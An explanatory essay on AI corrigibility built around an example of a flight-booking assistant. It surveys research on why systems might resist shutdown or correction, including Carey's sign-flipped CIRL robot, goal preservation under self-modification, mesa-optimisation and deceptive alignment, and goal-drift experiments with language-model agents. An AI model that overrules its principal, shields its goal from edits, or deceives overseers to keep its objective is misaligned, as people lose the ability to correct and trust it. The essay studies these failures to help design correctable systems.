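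But a more capable system might not find every error, because its prior and other built-in assumptions determine what it counts as an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single wrong sign causes this problem. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of assistance games that includes the off-switch game.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of robots, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot reads the −50 as +54.

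A faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one in either case. If the human orders the safe action, the robot can only conclude that the human made a mistake, and it takes the risky action anyway. This leads to the −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the human cannot make the average positive. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

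The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, as the theory recommends. It can also learn, but only about the size of the reward, and its mistake is in the sign. If Ana's assistant had wrongly recorded that she enjoys changing planes more when her back is worse, it would book more changes the more pain she reported.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command makes the average positive again, but a faulty robot will avoid situations in which it can receive the command, if it can.
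- A large reward for shutting down gives even a working robot a reason to shut itself down.
- A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the command costs it something, and fails if avoiding the command brings even a small gain.

Carey also found a case that the test by Milli and her coauthors would miss. Suppose Ana's assistant has one internal label, "process the booking", for both holding a fare and paying for it. During the trial period, she only asks it to hold fares. It records each request under that label, predicts them all correctly and passes the test. It then starts paying for every fare. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that is small enough to verify, works even when much of the system is wrong, and gives the rest of the system no incentive to remove it. He thought this was feasible within the same framework, but he left the design to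 others.

A broad prior might not prevent such errors. A designer would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers intractable, and then implement the prior without a serious bug. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that no amount of observed behaviour can correct a wrong assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes.

Yudkowsky replied to Russell that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone can currently state. If someone did find the right rule, people could safely leave the resulting AI in charge. But it would still not let them correct it, so a mistake in writing down the rule would be permanent.

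The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. Many researchers want corrigibility as insurance in case they fail to specify how an AI should learn values. Uncertainty about a reward doesn't insure against that failure, because it works only if the learning procedure eventually gives the right answer. But uncertainty can still be useful while a system has a lot left to learn. A developer who expected the learning to take a long time, or who expected the science of human decision-making to keep up with AI, could reasonably rely on it for a time.

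### What a repeated objection should teach

If Ana keeps refusing what her assistant is sure she wants, an assistant that reasons well should start to doubt its model of her. A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argued on these grounds that a system that updates its beliefs correctly never stops being correctable. Similarly, people are as sure as they can be that the sun will rise in the east, but they would change their minds after a few mornings when it didn't. The commenter also thought that a capable system would need fewer corrections as it learned, because it would find more of its own mistakes by asking questions and studying people.

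The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose the assistant puts the odds at a billion to one in favor of Ana liking cheap flights, and each of her objections is nine times as likely if the assistant is wrong as if it is right. Ten independent objections would be enough to make it think it was probably wrong.

However, the objections have to count as evidence. If the assistant has an explanation that predicts them equally well, such as "Ana panics about changing planes but is always glad afterwards", it learns no more from ten objections than from one. It may be right about this, as the toddler's car is. A system with no hypothesis close to the truth will also settle on the best of its wrong ones. A reasoner could respond to a long run of surprises by inventing new hypotheses, as scientists do, but the formal models here don't include that ability.

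An answer in the same discussion was that the assistant's behaviour is correctable at first, but the mechanism that produces it stops being correctable after enough updates. Corrigibility was supposed to survive the designers' mistakes, including mistakes about how the system should update. Gillen writes that this would require a system to remain unsure about some parts of its own reasoning while routinely becoming confident about other things. He thinks this is easy to build into a toy example but very hard to build into a practical reasoner.

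An Arbital entry explains that a system that sees people trying to shut it down can take that into account, but it will then trust its revised conclusion. People want it to infer that the revised conclusion will also be wrong. The entry compares this to a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent the traveller's situation, but the entry doesn't claim that any of them would produce a corrigible AI.

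### When wishes keep changing

Milli and Carey study robots that assume that what the human wants never changes. For such a robot, old evidence is as good as new, so its confidence can grow without limit. If people's wishes change, old evidence loses value and the robot always has something new to learn.

Suppose Ana chose one cheap flight a month for two years, and her assistant assumes that 10% of her choices go against her wishes by mistake. After her injury, she writes "direct flight, please". If the assistant also assumes that her wishes are fixed, it weighs 24 choices of cheap flights against one request for a direct flight. She would have to ask for direct flights 24 times to bring it back to even odds.

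Now suppose the assistant allows for a 3% chance each month that her wishes have changed. Before she writes, it is about 97% sure that she still prefers cheap flights. After one request for a direct flight, it estimates a 24% chance that her preference has changed. If her mistakes are independent, a second request the same day raises this to 74%, and a third raises it to 96%.

This also changes when the assistant would ask her. Suppose, as before, that a cheap flight with a change of planes is worth +10 if it suits her and −20 if it doesn't. Before her first request, the assistant would defer to her only if she erred less than about 6.5% of the time. She errs 10% of the time, so it books without asking. After one request, it would defer to someone who erred up to 38% of the time, so it asks her before booking.

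The assistant may again have reason to ask Ana, even if she says nothing. Under the earlier model of decay, an assistant that is certain of her preference today and learns nothing more for a year will be only 74% sure of it. Booking the cheap flight is then worth about 2.1, while letting Ana decide is worth 7.4 if she makes no errors.

So an assistant that expects its principal's wishes to change has a lasting reason to consult that person, provided it has a realistic estimate of how often those wishes change. If it put the chance of a change in any given month at one in a billion, it would dismiss Ana's first few requests much as the assistant with fixed assumptions does. Ana must also be the best source on how her wishes have changed. If the assistant could use her medical records to predict her wishes more accurately than she could state them, it would again have little to gain by asking.

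A system may also have a reason to ask what a person wants without having a reason to obey the answer. In the off-switch game, a robot that waits is committed to the human's decision, but a real assistant could ask Ana and then overrule her answer. And if her wishes will keep changing, the assistant can expect to be useful to her for years by following them, which gives it one more reason to avoid being switched off.

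## When the stored model becomes the system's own objective

An assistant that overrules Ana because it is confident about her wishes still uses its stored model as evidence of what she wants, so enough contrary evidence would change its bookings. Suppose the assistant instead uses the model as its goal. If the goal is to book cheap flights and Ana writes "direct flight, please", her message gives the assistant no reason to revise the goal, because the goal isn't a belief about what she wants. The message only makes the goal harder to reach, so the assistant might dismiss it as a mistake or plan around it as it would a sold-out fare.

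*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes such an agent as confusing an obstacle it should overcome with one it shouldn't. Agents are useful partly because they persist. If the airline's website crashes, Ana wants the assistant to try again. A change in her instructions also blocks the booking it had planned, and an assistant that treats the change like the crash will try to get past it too.

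Agents can persist with a goal without becoming rigid. *Proactive AI* (2026) summarises two classic accounts of how. Bratman and colleagues treated plans as partial commitments, which spare an agent from reconsidering everything at every moment. Cohen and Levesque formalised when a change in beliefs permits an agent to drop a goal. Ana's assistant could hold "book the cheapest fare" as such a goal, keep trying when websites fail, and drop it if it learns that she no longer wants it. The stored model has become the assistant's own objective when nothing the assistant could learn about Ana's wishes would lead it to drop the goal.

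### Four tests for a detached copy

While Ana's wishes stay the same, an assistant that uses its stored copy of them as evidence of what she wants books the same flights as one that uses the copy as its goal. Four tests can distinguish the two, though an assistant can fail any of them for a less worrying reason.

| Test | Copy used as evidence | Copy used as the goal | A less worrying reason for failing |
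|---|---|---|---|
| Ana sincerely corrects the assistant. Does the booking change? | Yes, once the evidence is strong enough | No | It never retrieved her message |
| It learns that its source data were wrong. Does the booking change? | Yes | No | It kept no record of where the entry came from |
| It can update the copy or shield it from edits. Which does it do? | Updates it | Shields it | It suspects that a thief is making the edits |
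| It books a cheap flight over her objection. Does it count this as success? | No | Yes | Its software marks every completed booking as a success |

One correction may not be enough for the first test, because an assistant that treats Ana's words as evidence may still weigh them against years of cheap bookings. A tester would have to keep adding evidence until any sensible estimate of what she wants had changed.

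For the second test, suppose Ana's employer paid for those trips and allowed only the cheapest fare. Her bookings then show almost nothing about what she likes, and an assistant that inferred her preference from them should abandon the inference. But a goal can outlast the reason someone acquired it. A person who finds out that advertising gave them a taste for an expensive coffee may still like it just as much. This test has an advantage over a plain correction because Ana isn't giving an order, so the assistant can't pass just by being obedient.

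The third test is whether the system acts to prevent correction, beyond merely failing to respond to it. A printed list of Ana's preferences would fail the first two tests because it never changes, but it does nothing to stop someone from crossing out a line. An assistant that saves a hidden backup before she edits its notes is acting to keep its copy of her preferences in force. The fourth test is what the assistant is aiming at. An assistant that serves Ana might overrule her by mistake, but once it learned that she was right, it would treat the booking as a failure and look for a refund.

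The first test has a simple formal version. Let A_t be the flight that the assistant books from a fixed set of options. The copy is detached if:

> I( A_t ; U_t | Û_s ) = 0, although D_t contains evidence about U_t

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The condition means that someone who already knew the copy would learn nothing more about Ana's present wishes from the booking. Suppose the copy favours cheap flights, but Ana is now equally likely to want a cheap flight or a direct one. She tells the assistant which she wants. If the assistant always books what she asks for, the booking provides 1 bit about her wishes. If it still does so but she misstates her wishes 10% of the time, the booking provides 0.53 bits. If the assistant books the cheap flight whatever she says, the booking provides 0 bits.

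The formula is only an illustration. An assistant that never opened her messages would also score zero, whatever its goal. And the formula covers only the choice of flight. If an assistant always booked the cheap flight but hid the confirmation whenever she objected, it would be responding to her wishes in order to defeat them, and the formula would not measure that response.

A detached copy can be accurate as long as Ana likes cheap flights, so she may not discover the problem until she wants something else.

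### How training can produce one

An assistant can have a goal such as "book cheap flights" without anyone writing it in. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained how training could produce such a goal. Training searches through possible versions of a neural network for one that scores well on the *base objective*, which the developers chose. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well on some objective, which the paper calls the *mesa-objective*. Developers select networks by their results, so they never choose the mesa-objective directly, and it only has to produce good results on the training tasks.

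The paper gives the example of an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but it would get exactly the same reward by aiming for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to aim for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

This was a thought experiment, but researchers later saw the same failure in trained agents and called it *goal misgeneralisation*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still get past the obstacles, but it hadn't learned the intended goal of reaching the coin. Ana's two years of cheap flights are like the red doors. She would have approved of the same bookings whether an assistant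 had learned to book what she wants or to book the cheapest flight, so her approval couldn't determine which of them it learned.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for the base objective to get into a system. Training can adjust the system's own objective until it matches, which they call *internalisation*. Or the system can *model* the base objective, learning about it from its inputs as it learns other facts. A system that only models the objective knows what its developers reward, but it may or may not aim at that. This gives three ways in which a system could come to score well:

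| Result of training | What the system aims at | What it does with new information about the base objective |
|---|---|---|
| Internal alignment | Its own copy of the base objective | Leaves its aim as it was |
| Corrigible alignment | Whatever its world-model identifies as the base objective | Changes what it pursues |
| Deceptive alignment | Something else | Uses it to score well for as long as anyone might modify it |

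An internally aligned system is a success by the developers' measure, but it has no incentive to revise its objective when it learns more about what they were rewarding. If they trained an assistant on the wishes Ana had before her injury, the more exactly it internalised those wishes, the more closely it would follow them after the injury.

Corrigible alignment points the system to the base objective, which may not be what the developers intended. If they used a reward model, the system would track that model, and Ana's objection would matter only if somebody fed it into the model.

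Internalising a substitute for the base objective can also save computation. A system that aims at what Ana wants has to work out, at every decision, what she wants and which flights provide it. Training could instead give it a *proxy*, an aim such as low prices that usually goes along with her wishes. That reasoning is then built in during training, and the system can spend its time finding better flights. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary.

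A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when a proxy works better. In the time available, an assistant can examine 100 flights if it looks only at prices, but only 20 if it has to work out how much Ana would like each one. Suppose cheapness and her liking both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The flight she would like best out of 20 has an average liking score of about 1.87. The cheapest of 100 has an average score of about 2.51 times the correlation between cheapness and her liking. If that correlation is 0.9 during training, the price-only assistant averages 2.26 and does better, as it would at any correlation above about 0.74. If the correlation falls to 0.2 after her injury, its average drops to 0.50.

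Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to save more work in complex environments, which also offer more proxies to choose from. However, they note that a network has to store an internalised objective in full, while a system with a pointer can look up the details when it needs them. Training that favours simple networks might therefore favour the pointer, though it might equally favour a deceptive system, which can also look up the details.

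They called this work speculative. They expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and noted that without a precise definition of an optimiser, it was hard to tell whether a network was one. The four tests partly avoid this difficulty because they mostly concern what a system does.

### Why a system may keep the objective it has

An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it, so it seems to have a reason to preserve its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds. They imagined an agent that can replace its own utility function at any step. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it install a function that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

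As with the box that scored Ana's trips, the agent gains by installing the new function if it judges future outcomes by whichever function it has at the time. It refuses if it judges them by its present function and correctly predicts how the change would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever changes this second kind of agent makes to itself, its later actions remain the best ones according to its original function.

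In the first flight example, the cheap flight was worth −270 by the assistant's old model of Ana, and the direct one −390. If the assistant lets her replace the model, it will book direct flights from then on, and each will score 120 points lower by the old model, a loss of 1,200 points over ten trips. An assistant that aims at U_t gains by accepting the correction. By its best estimate of her present wishes, the flights are worth −640 and −390, so each trip scores 250 points higher. This assistant also has a reason to preserve its goal, but it can do that while changing everything it believes about what she wants.

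This works only if learning changes the assistant's beliefs but not its goal. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that learns values by rewriting its utility function as evidence arrives. They warn that if such an agent judges by its present function, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because a successor with a revised function would make choices that the present function rates as worse. They also warn that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in the original function.

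The theorem covers only changes the agent makes to itself, and it assumes the agent plans perfectly and knows what each change would do. Current assistants don't meet those conditions, so the theorem is a reason to choose the goal carefully but doesn't predict how they will respond to an edited profile.

### Goals in current systems

Researchers have measured how well language models keep and change goals, though they didn't design these experiments to find detached copies. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. In their simulation, a model managed a portfolio of shares. Its instructions set a lasting goal of low carbon emissions, but told it to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. The model then had to notice the fund's size and switch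 back to the emissions goal. If it kept pursuing profit, it would be treating what was meant as a temporary step as its main goal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back reliably even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, and its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. The models generally drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

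To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. They then restored the profit phase but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most in this one too. This suggests that they were continuing whatever pattern was in their context, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

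The researchers also asked each model to state its goal at the end of a run. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs under added pressure. Stating the wrong goal comes close to failing the fourth test. But a model that continues the pattern of its earlier trades may also continue that pattern when it states its goal.

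*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with newer models and added a test in which the instructions change. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited its original instructions to call for low emissions, without telling it, and watched 10 more rounds. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering was good at switching.

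Qwen and the standard Sonnet failed something like the first test, but Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had missed the edit or noticed and ignored it. The new goal appeared only at the start of a long record of trading for profit, and after the edit the simulated news and messages pressed the model to put profit first. In another experiment, the instructions called for profit and a user's message immediately afterwards asked for low emissions. The standard Sonnet consistently followed the user. That experiment had neither the trading record nor the pressure, so one or both of these probably kept Sonnet on the old goal after the edit, and a settled aim of making profits is a less likely explanation.

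A record can have this effect even if a different model produced it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted pressure to abandon their goal, but they drifted too when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed. Ana's assistant could be vulnerable in the same way. If it can see a long log of its own cheap bookings, the log may work as a stored model of her, even after she has corrected her profile.

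Goal-drift scores also need careful reading, because some of these tests reward a model for sticking to its first instructions, which is the wrong behavior when Ana changes her mind. Menon and colleagues make the related point that agents more robust to drift may also lack corrigibility.

Other tests let the user change the goal openly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, into conversations in which the user replaced some requirements and withdrew others. Eight models got full marks on 58–64% of tasks when they received the final request directly, and on 18–26% in the hardest conversations. Conversation length alone explained little of the loss. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a direct request, 0.73 for a long conversation without revisions, and 0.47 for an equally long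 conversation with revisions.

The team then added software that kept a list of the requirements still in force. This raised one model's average from 0.37 to 0.47, and a perfect list raised it to 0.55. If the model had adopted the user's first request as its own goal, a better list would probably have made little difference. Part of its trouble seems to be working out what the user now wants. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from conclusions that the model drew from an old requirement and left in the conversation after the requirement no longer applied. In Ana's case, the assistant might delete "cheapest fare" but keep the shortlist of flights it had chosen by price.

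In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 181 tasks. In one example, a user requests a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, then during the search asks for only nonstop flights or for an overnight flight instead. Immediately after a user revised a request, five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded suitably 67–69% of the time, according to an AI judge.

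The results show no consistent attachment to the original request. If these agents were attached to their first goal, they should have more trouble when the user replaces a requirement than when the user adds one. All five models did score lower on replacements in tasks from one source, but they scored higher on replacements in harder tasks from another source. The tasks differed in other ways too.

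An agent may also keep pursuing an old request simply because it handles revisions crudely. According to *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026), when a user revises a request, current agents either start again or keep answering the abandoned one. Starting again wastes results that are still valid, which in one set of tasks accounted for 43% of the cost of a typical revision. When Ana asks for a direct flight, a better assistant would keep her dates and passport details and discard the ranking by price.

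Reports in 2026 of agents exceeding their authorised scope are mainly evidence about scope, because an agent that does something nobody allowed may still be pursuing its user's present request too hard, and the software that runs it may be pushing it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents with and without such a push. In the version with the push, the software instructs the agent to finish the job and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. Each reminder is labelled as not coming from the user, so that the agent doesn't mistake it for the user's insistence or permission. If agents broke more rules in this version, the push to finish would be at least part of the cause. To find out whether an agent is pursuing a detached copy of the user's goal, a tester would have to withdraw the goal and see whether the agent kept pursuing it.

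*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that current language models have almost the opposite fault, since they rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt and lose track of earlier commitments. That fits many of the results above, but the experiments on drift and revision used goals supplied in a prompt. Training may give a model other goals, and Arike and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models sometimes try to preserve their values without being told to. Editing an assistant's notes about Ana wouldn't remove a goal learned in training.

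### The case for values of a system's own

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and others hold that a system with good values of its own would be safer than one whose goal is to satisfy an evaluator. An assistant that aims for Ana's approval can gain from a booking whose problems she doesn't notice, but one that cares about her recovery can't, because fooling her doesn't help her back heal.

Turner's approach treats a person's values as many separate influences on their decisions, acquired through experience. This can make values sturdier than a single formula would be. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may stop leaving them offerings, but they go on protecting their family, because few of their values depended on that belief.

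A system could also have values that don't copy Ana's preferences, such as wanting people to have plenty of resources and use them freely and wisely for their own purposes. An assistant with that value would book the direct flight when Ana asked for it, and something else when she changed her mind. It would pass the first test without its objective changing. A system can therefore have its own objective and still track its principal, as long as the objective gives enough weight to what the principal wants now.

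Demski would rather start with the abstract goal of learning what people value. He thinks that once a system understands this task, later mistakes about particular values are easier to correct, and the system may correct many of them itself. He also doubts that people would agree on which values to instil directly, or choose well if they did. One reply is that nobody knows which kind of goal is harder to train. "Do right by people, whatever people turn out to be" is an unusual thing to value, whereas many people already want others to be free to run their own lives.

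Suppose training gets a value slightly wrong, and the assistant learns to care more about Ana spending her money wisely than about her spending it freely. It might refuse, for her own good, to book an expensive direct flight. By the argument about goal preservation, a capable enough version would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change that value. A pointer can go wrong similarly if training makes it point to her approval instead of her wishes. Caring about Ana's health wouldn't protect her from either mistake, but caring that she can overrule the assistant might, if training got that value right.

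## Combining a stored model with live correction

An assistant can keep a model of Ana and still let her decide if it uses the model only where she hasn't said what she wants. It can use the model to choose the airline, the seat and the time of day. If she writes "direct flight tonight", the assistant follows that request without weighing it against two years of cheap bookings. It may check that she sent the message and meant it, and it should respect any arrangement she made in advance to hold herself to an earlier wish. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when she says nothing and the model may be out of date.

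### When to ask

A question costs Ana a little time whenever the assistant asks it, while a wrong guess costs her more but happens less often. A simple rule compares the two:

> ask if P(the copy is wrong) × loss if it is wrong > cost of interrupting

Suppose a wrong booking costs Ana the equivalent of $50 and a question costs her the equivalent of $5. The assistant should then ask her when the chance of an error is above 10%. In the earlier model of decay, with two options and a 3% chance each month that she switches, the chance of an error passes 10% in the fourth month.

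| Months since Ana last confirmed the preference | Chance that the copy is wrong | Expected loss from relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $1.50 |
| 2 | 5.8% | $2.91 |
| 3 | 8.5% | $4.24 |
| 4 | 11.0% | $5.48 |

These figures are for a single booking. If Ana takes three trips a month and wouldn't notice a mistake until afterwards, asking once protects all three bookings. The possible loss is then $150, so the assistant should ask in the second month.

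The rule works badly for actions that nobody can undo. If the assistant holds the wrong fare for a day, Ana can let the hold lapse, but if it sends her medical records to the wrong company, she can't get them back. If that loss would be $20,000, the assistant should ask under the rule whenever the chance of an error is above 0.025%, and no assistant can estimate its errors that finely. It is safer to require the assistant to ask before certain actions, however confident it is.

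The rule also assumes that Ana's answers are always right. If she answers carelessly some of the time and the assistant does what she says, the comparison becomes:

> ask if ( P(the copy is wrong) − P(her answer is wrong) ) × loss > cost of interrupting

If 5% of her answers are careless, the assistant waits until the sixth month to ask. If it thought she was wrong 40% of the time, it would never ask. Frequent questions can also make answers worse, as Anthropic found with people approving Claude Code's commands. An assistant that saves its questions for important decisions is more likely to get careful answers.

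Another weakness is that the assistant estimates its own chance of being wrong. If it estimates that Ana's preferences change at 0.3% a month when the true rate is 3%, it will wait until the 38th month to ask. By then the copy is wrong 45% of the time. A partial remedy is to schedule a few questions that the assistant can't cancel, then compare its predictions with her answers. If it estimated a 1% chance of error but four of twenty checks found one, it should ask much more often.

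### Memory that can expire

A memory that never changes can't tell the assistant when to ask. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, instead treat memory as a belief about what the user wants now. They describe how that belief should change with a standard formula:

> b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_(t−1)) b_(t−1)(z_(t−1)) dz_(t−1)

Here z_t is what the user wants at time t, o_t is the latest thing they said or did, and b_t is the assistant's belief after taking o_t into account. The integral adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the user's wishes have changed since. The assistant then gives more weight to the wishes that would make o_t likely. The symbol ∝ means that it rescales the results to add up to one.

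For example, suppose the assistant was 95% sure last month that Ana didn't mind changing planes. Allowing for a 3% chance that her preference has changed lowers this to 92%. Relying on the stored model would now cost her $3.85 on average, so the assistant doesn't ask. Then she asks it to find a physiotherapist. If that request is four times as likely from someone who now wants direct flights as from someone who doesn't mind changing planes, the assistant's confidence falls to 75%. The expected loss rises to about $12.50, so the assistant should ask her before booking, even though she hasn't mentioned flights.

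HabitusMem doesn't calculate these probabilities. Lu and colleagues use the formula to decide what a memory should contain, and they train a language model to write it as text. Each record has four parts:

- The claim is a fact, preference or constraint, such as "prefers direct flights".
- The evidence is the messages or choices that support the claim.
- The scope is where the claim applies, such as all trips or this delivery only.
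- The status is active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it.

A 9-billion-parameter model writes these records, and a separate agent acts on them. The model rereads the original conversations whenever the history or the request changes, and it keeps no records between requests. This helps with the problem of detached copies, because a mistaken record doesn't become the starting point for the next one. But the model can take in only a limited amount of text. In one of the two main tests, it read only the first 32,000 characters of each history, so it would have missed anything the user said later.

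That test, PersonaMem-v2, asks 5,000 questions about users whose preferences change. With one agent, HabitusMem got 53.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 48.9% for the best rival memory system and 56.9% for an agent that could see the full history. On VitaBench 2.0, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1% of tasks with HabitusMem and 13.0% with the full history. A second agent improved from 11.0% to 12.8%. The records take up about 500 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the full history, but they don't make the agents reliable.

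Most of the gain in answering questions came from writing records for the request at hand. When Lu and colleagues hid the request from the record writer, accuracy fell to about 40% with one agent and 34% with the other. Removing the training examples about revising old records changed accuracy little (up 0.7 points with one agent, down 1.1 with the other). A version without the evidence, scope and status fields scored only one or two points lower. These results support tailoring memory to the decision, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the system keeps up with changing wishes.

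CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside their test of outdated memories, revises its records when new evidence arrives. It looks for old entries that the evidence might affect, including entries on related subjects, such as an entry about commuting that a broken leg could affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. When the user later asks for something, the system relies only on entries that are still active.

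An "unknown" label is useful because new evidence can undermine an old preference without revealing a new one. If Ana mentions her back injury, the assistant may not be able to tell whether she wants a direct flight or two short ones with a long stop between them. But it should no longer assume she is happy to run between gates, so this is a good time to ask.

With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was especially good at rejecting questions that assumed an outdated fact, scoring 78% and 75% on the two kinds of scenario. It did much worse on ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, scoring 32% and 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on those requests when given the full history. Chao and colleagues fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and didn't take them from the test, but they designed both the system and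 the test, so the results need independent checking.

### Preferences that a person withdraws

People sometimes withdraw a preference without replacing it. Ana might tell her assistant to stop assuming that she wants the cheapest fare, without saying what she wants instead. Lu and colleagues tested agents on short invented histories, with ten cases of each kind:

| What the agent had to recognise | Correct answers, Qwen agent | Correct answers, DeepSeek agent |
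|---|---|---|
| A new preference had replaced the old one | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The preference applied only with a partner, and the user was alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The user had withdrawn the preference | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The memory recorded the withdrawal in all ten cases, but the agents usually acted on the preference anyway. Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, though the gap between replaced and withdrawn preferences is large. The gap may arise because a replacement gives the agent something else to do, while a withdrawal only rules something out. The record of the withdrawal may also remind the agent of the preference it should ignore.

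Deleting a retracted preference from memory might not stop a system from acting on it. In an example from PersonaMem-v2, a user asks the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture and later asks for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers appeal to the old preference in different words. An agent rejected all three because its memory listed the preference as retracted. Without that record, it would have had only the user's original remark about modernist architecture, or nothing, to guide it.

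In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that tests encourage this mistake. Preference tests score an agent higher the more closely it follows what a user once said. They say that no current preference test rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference it had stored. That is too strong, because PersonaMem-v2 includes requests to forget. But their broader criticism seems fair, since they found that only 72 of the 435 works they reviewed dealt with what gives a stored item authority to influence an action.

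An agent can apply a preference too widely even if the user never withdraws it. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent could gradually come to treat a liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation before a purchase. Ana may have wanted fewer questions about seats without agreeing to let the assistant spend $900 without asking. A record of a preference should therefore include both when it applies and the limits of what it permits.

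Withdrawing a preference should also affect anything the assistant derived from it, such as a shortlist ranked by price or a summary describing Ana as thrifty. Ding and colleagues report that current systems handle such dependencies badly. In one test they cite, systems scored 3% at carrying a change through to related memories. Another study found that keeping an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than having no memory, because the agent could not correct it. Recording sources first fixed this. With Ana's original bookings on file, the assistant could discover that her employer had chosen the fares and drop its conclusion about her tastes.

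### Goals that accept replacement

Better records don't help if the assistant has come to treat its stored model of the person as its goal. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a way to make such an assistant accept a new goal, whatever its current one.

The method starts by letting the assistant reject corrections at no cost. This seems to be the opposite of what a developer wants, but it removes the reason to resist in any other way. An assistant that can simply decline Ana's correction has nothing to gain from blocking her messages. The developer then scores each action as if the assistant were going to reject corrections, and adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts them:

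> new score = value of the action if the assistant rejected corrections + δ if it accepts them

Suppose Ana is about to replace the goal of booking cheap flights. By that goal, carrying on is worth 10, blocking her messages costs 1, and accepting the new goal leaves nothing. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| What the assistant does | Score by the old goal | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her messages alone and rejects the correction | 10 | 10 |
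| Blocks her messages and would reject a correction | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks her messages but would accept a correction | 9 | 9.1 |
| Leaves her messages alone and accepts the correction | 0 | 10.1 |

The assistant maximises the new score one step at a time. It can still plan ahead, because each action's score includes its predicted long-term results. But it ignores the scores it will receive later, so it has no reason to protect its present goal in order to earn them. Hudson proves that, under his assumptions, the assistant pursues its original goal just as well as before until a correction arrives, and then accepts the correction.

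Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this assistant doesn't need to be unsure about what Ana wants, so learning more about her doesn't weaken its reason to accept correction. It would pass the earlier test of whether a system shields its copy from edits. But it would still count a cheap flight as a success until someone replaced its goal. The method only covers corrections sent through a channel the developer has approved, so the assistant might not respond to a remark about her back. Someone would still have to notice the problem and send a correction through that channel.

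The proof also requires that blocking the channel have some downside for the assistant, which would otherwise be indifferent between blocking it and leaving it alone. The original goal can't include avoiding corrections for its own sake. The guarantee of equal performance also assumes that the assistant's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. If people treated a correctable assistant differently, its results could change, though Hudson expects that they would cooperate with it more.

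The method also doesn't require the assistant to tell Ana what she needs to know. Hudson suggests including that requirement in the original goal. A correction may come too late to prevent harm, or people may not know what the new goal should be.

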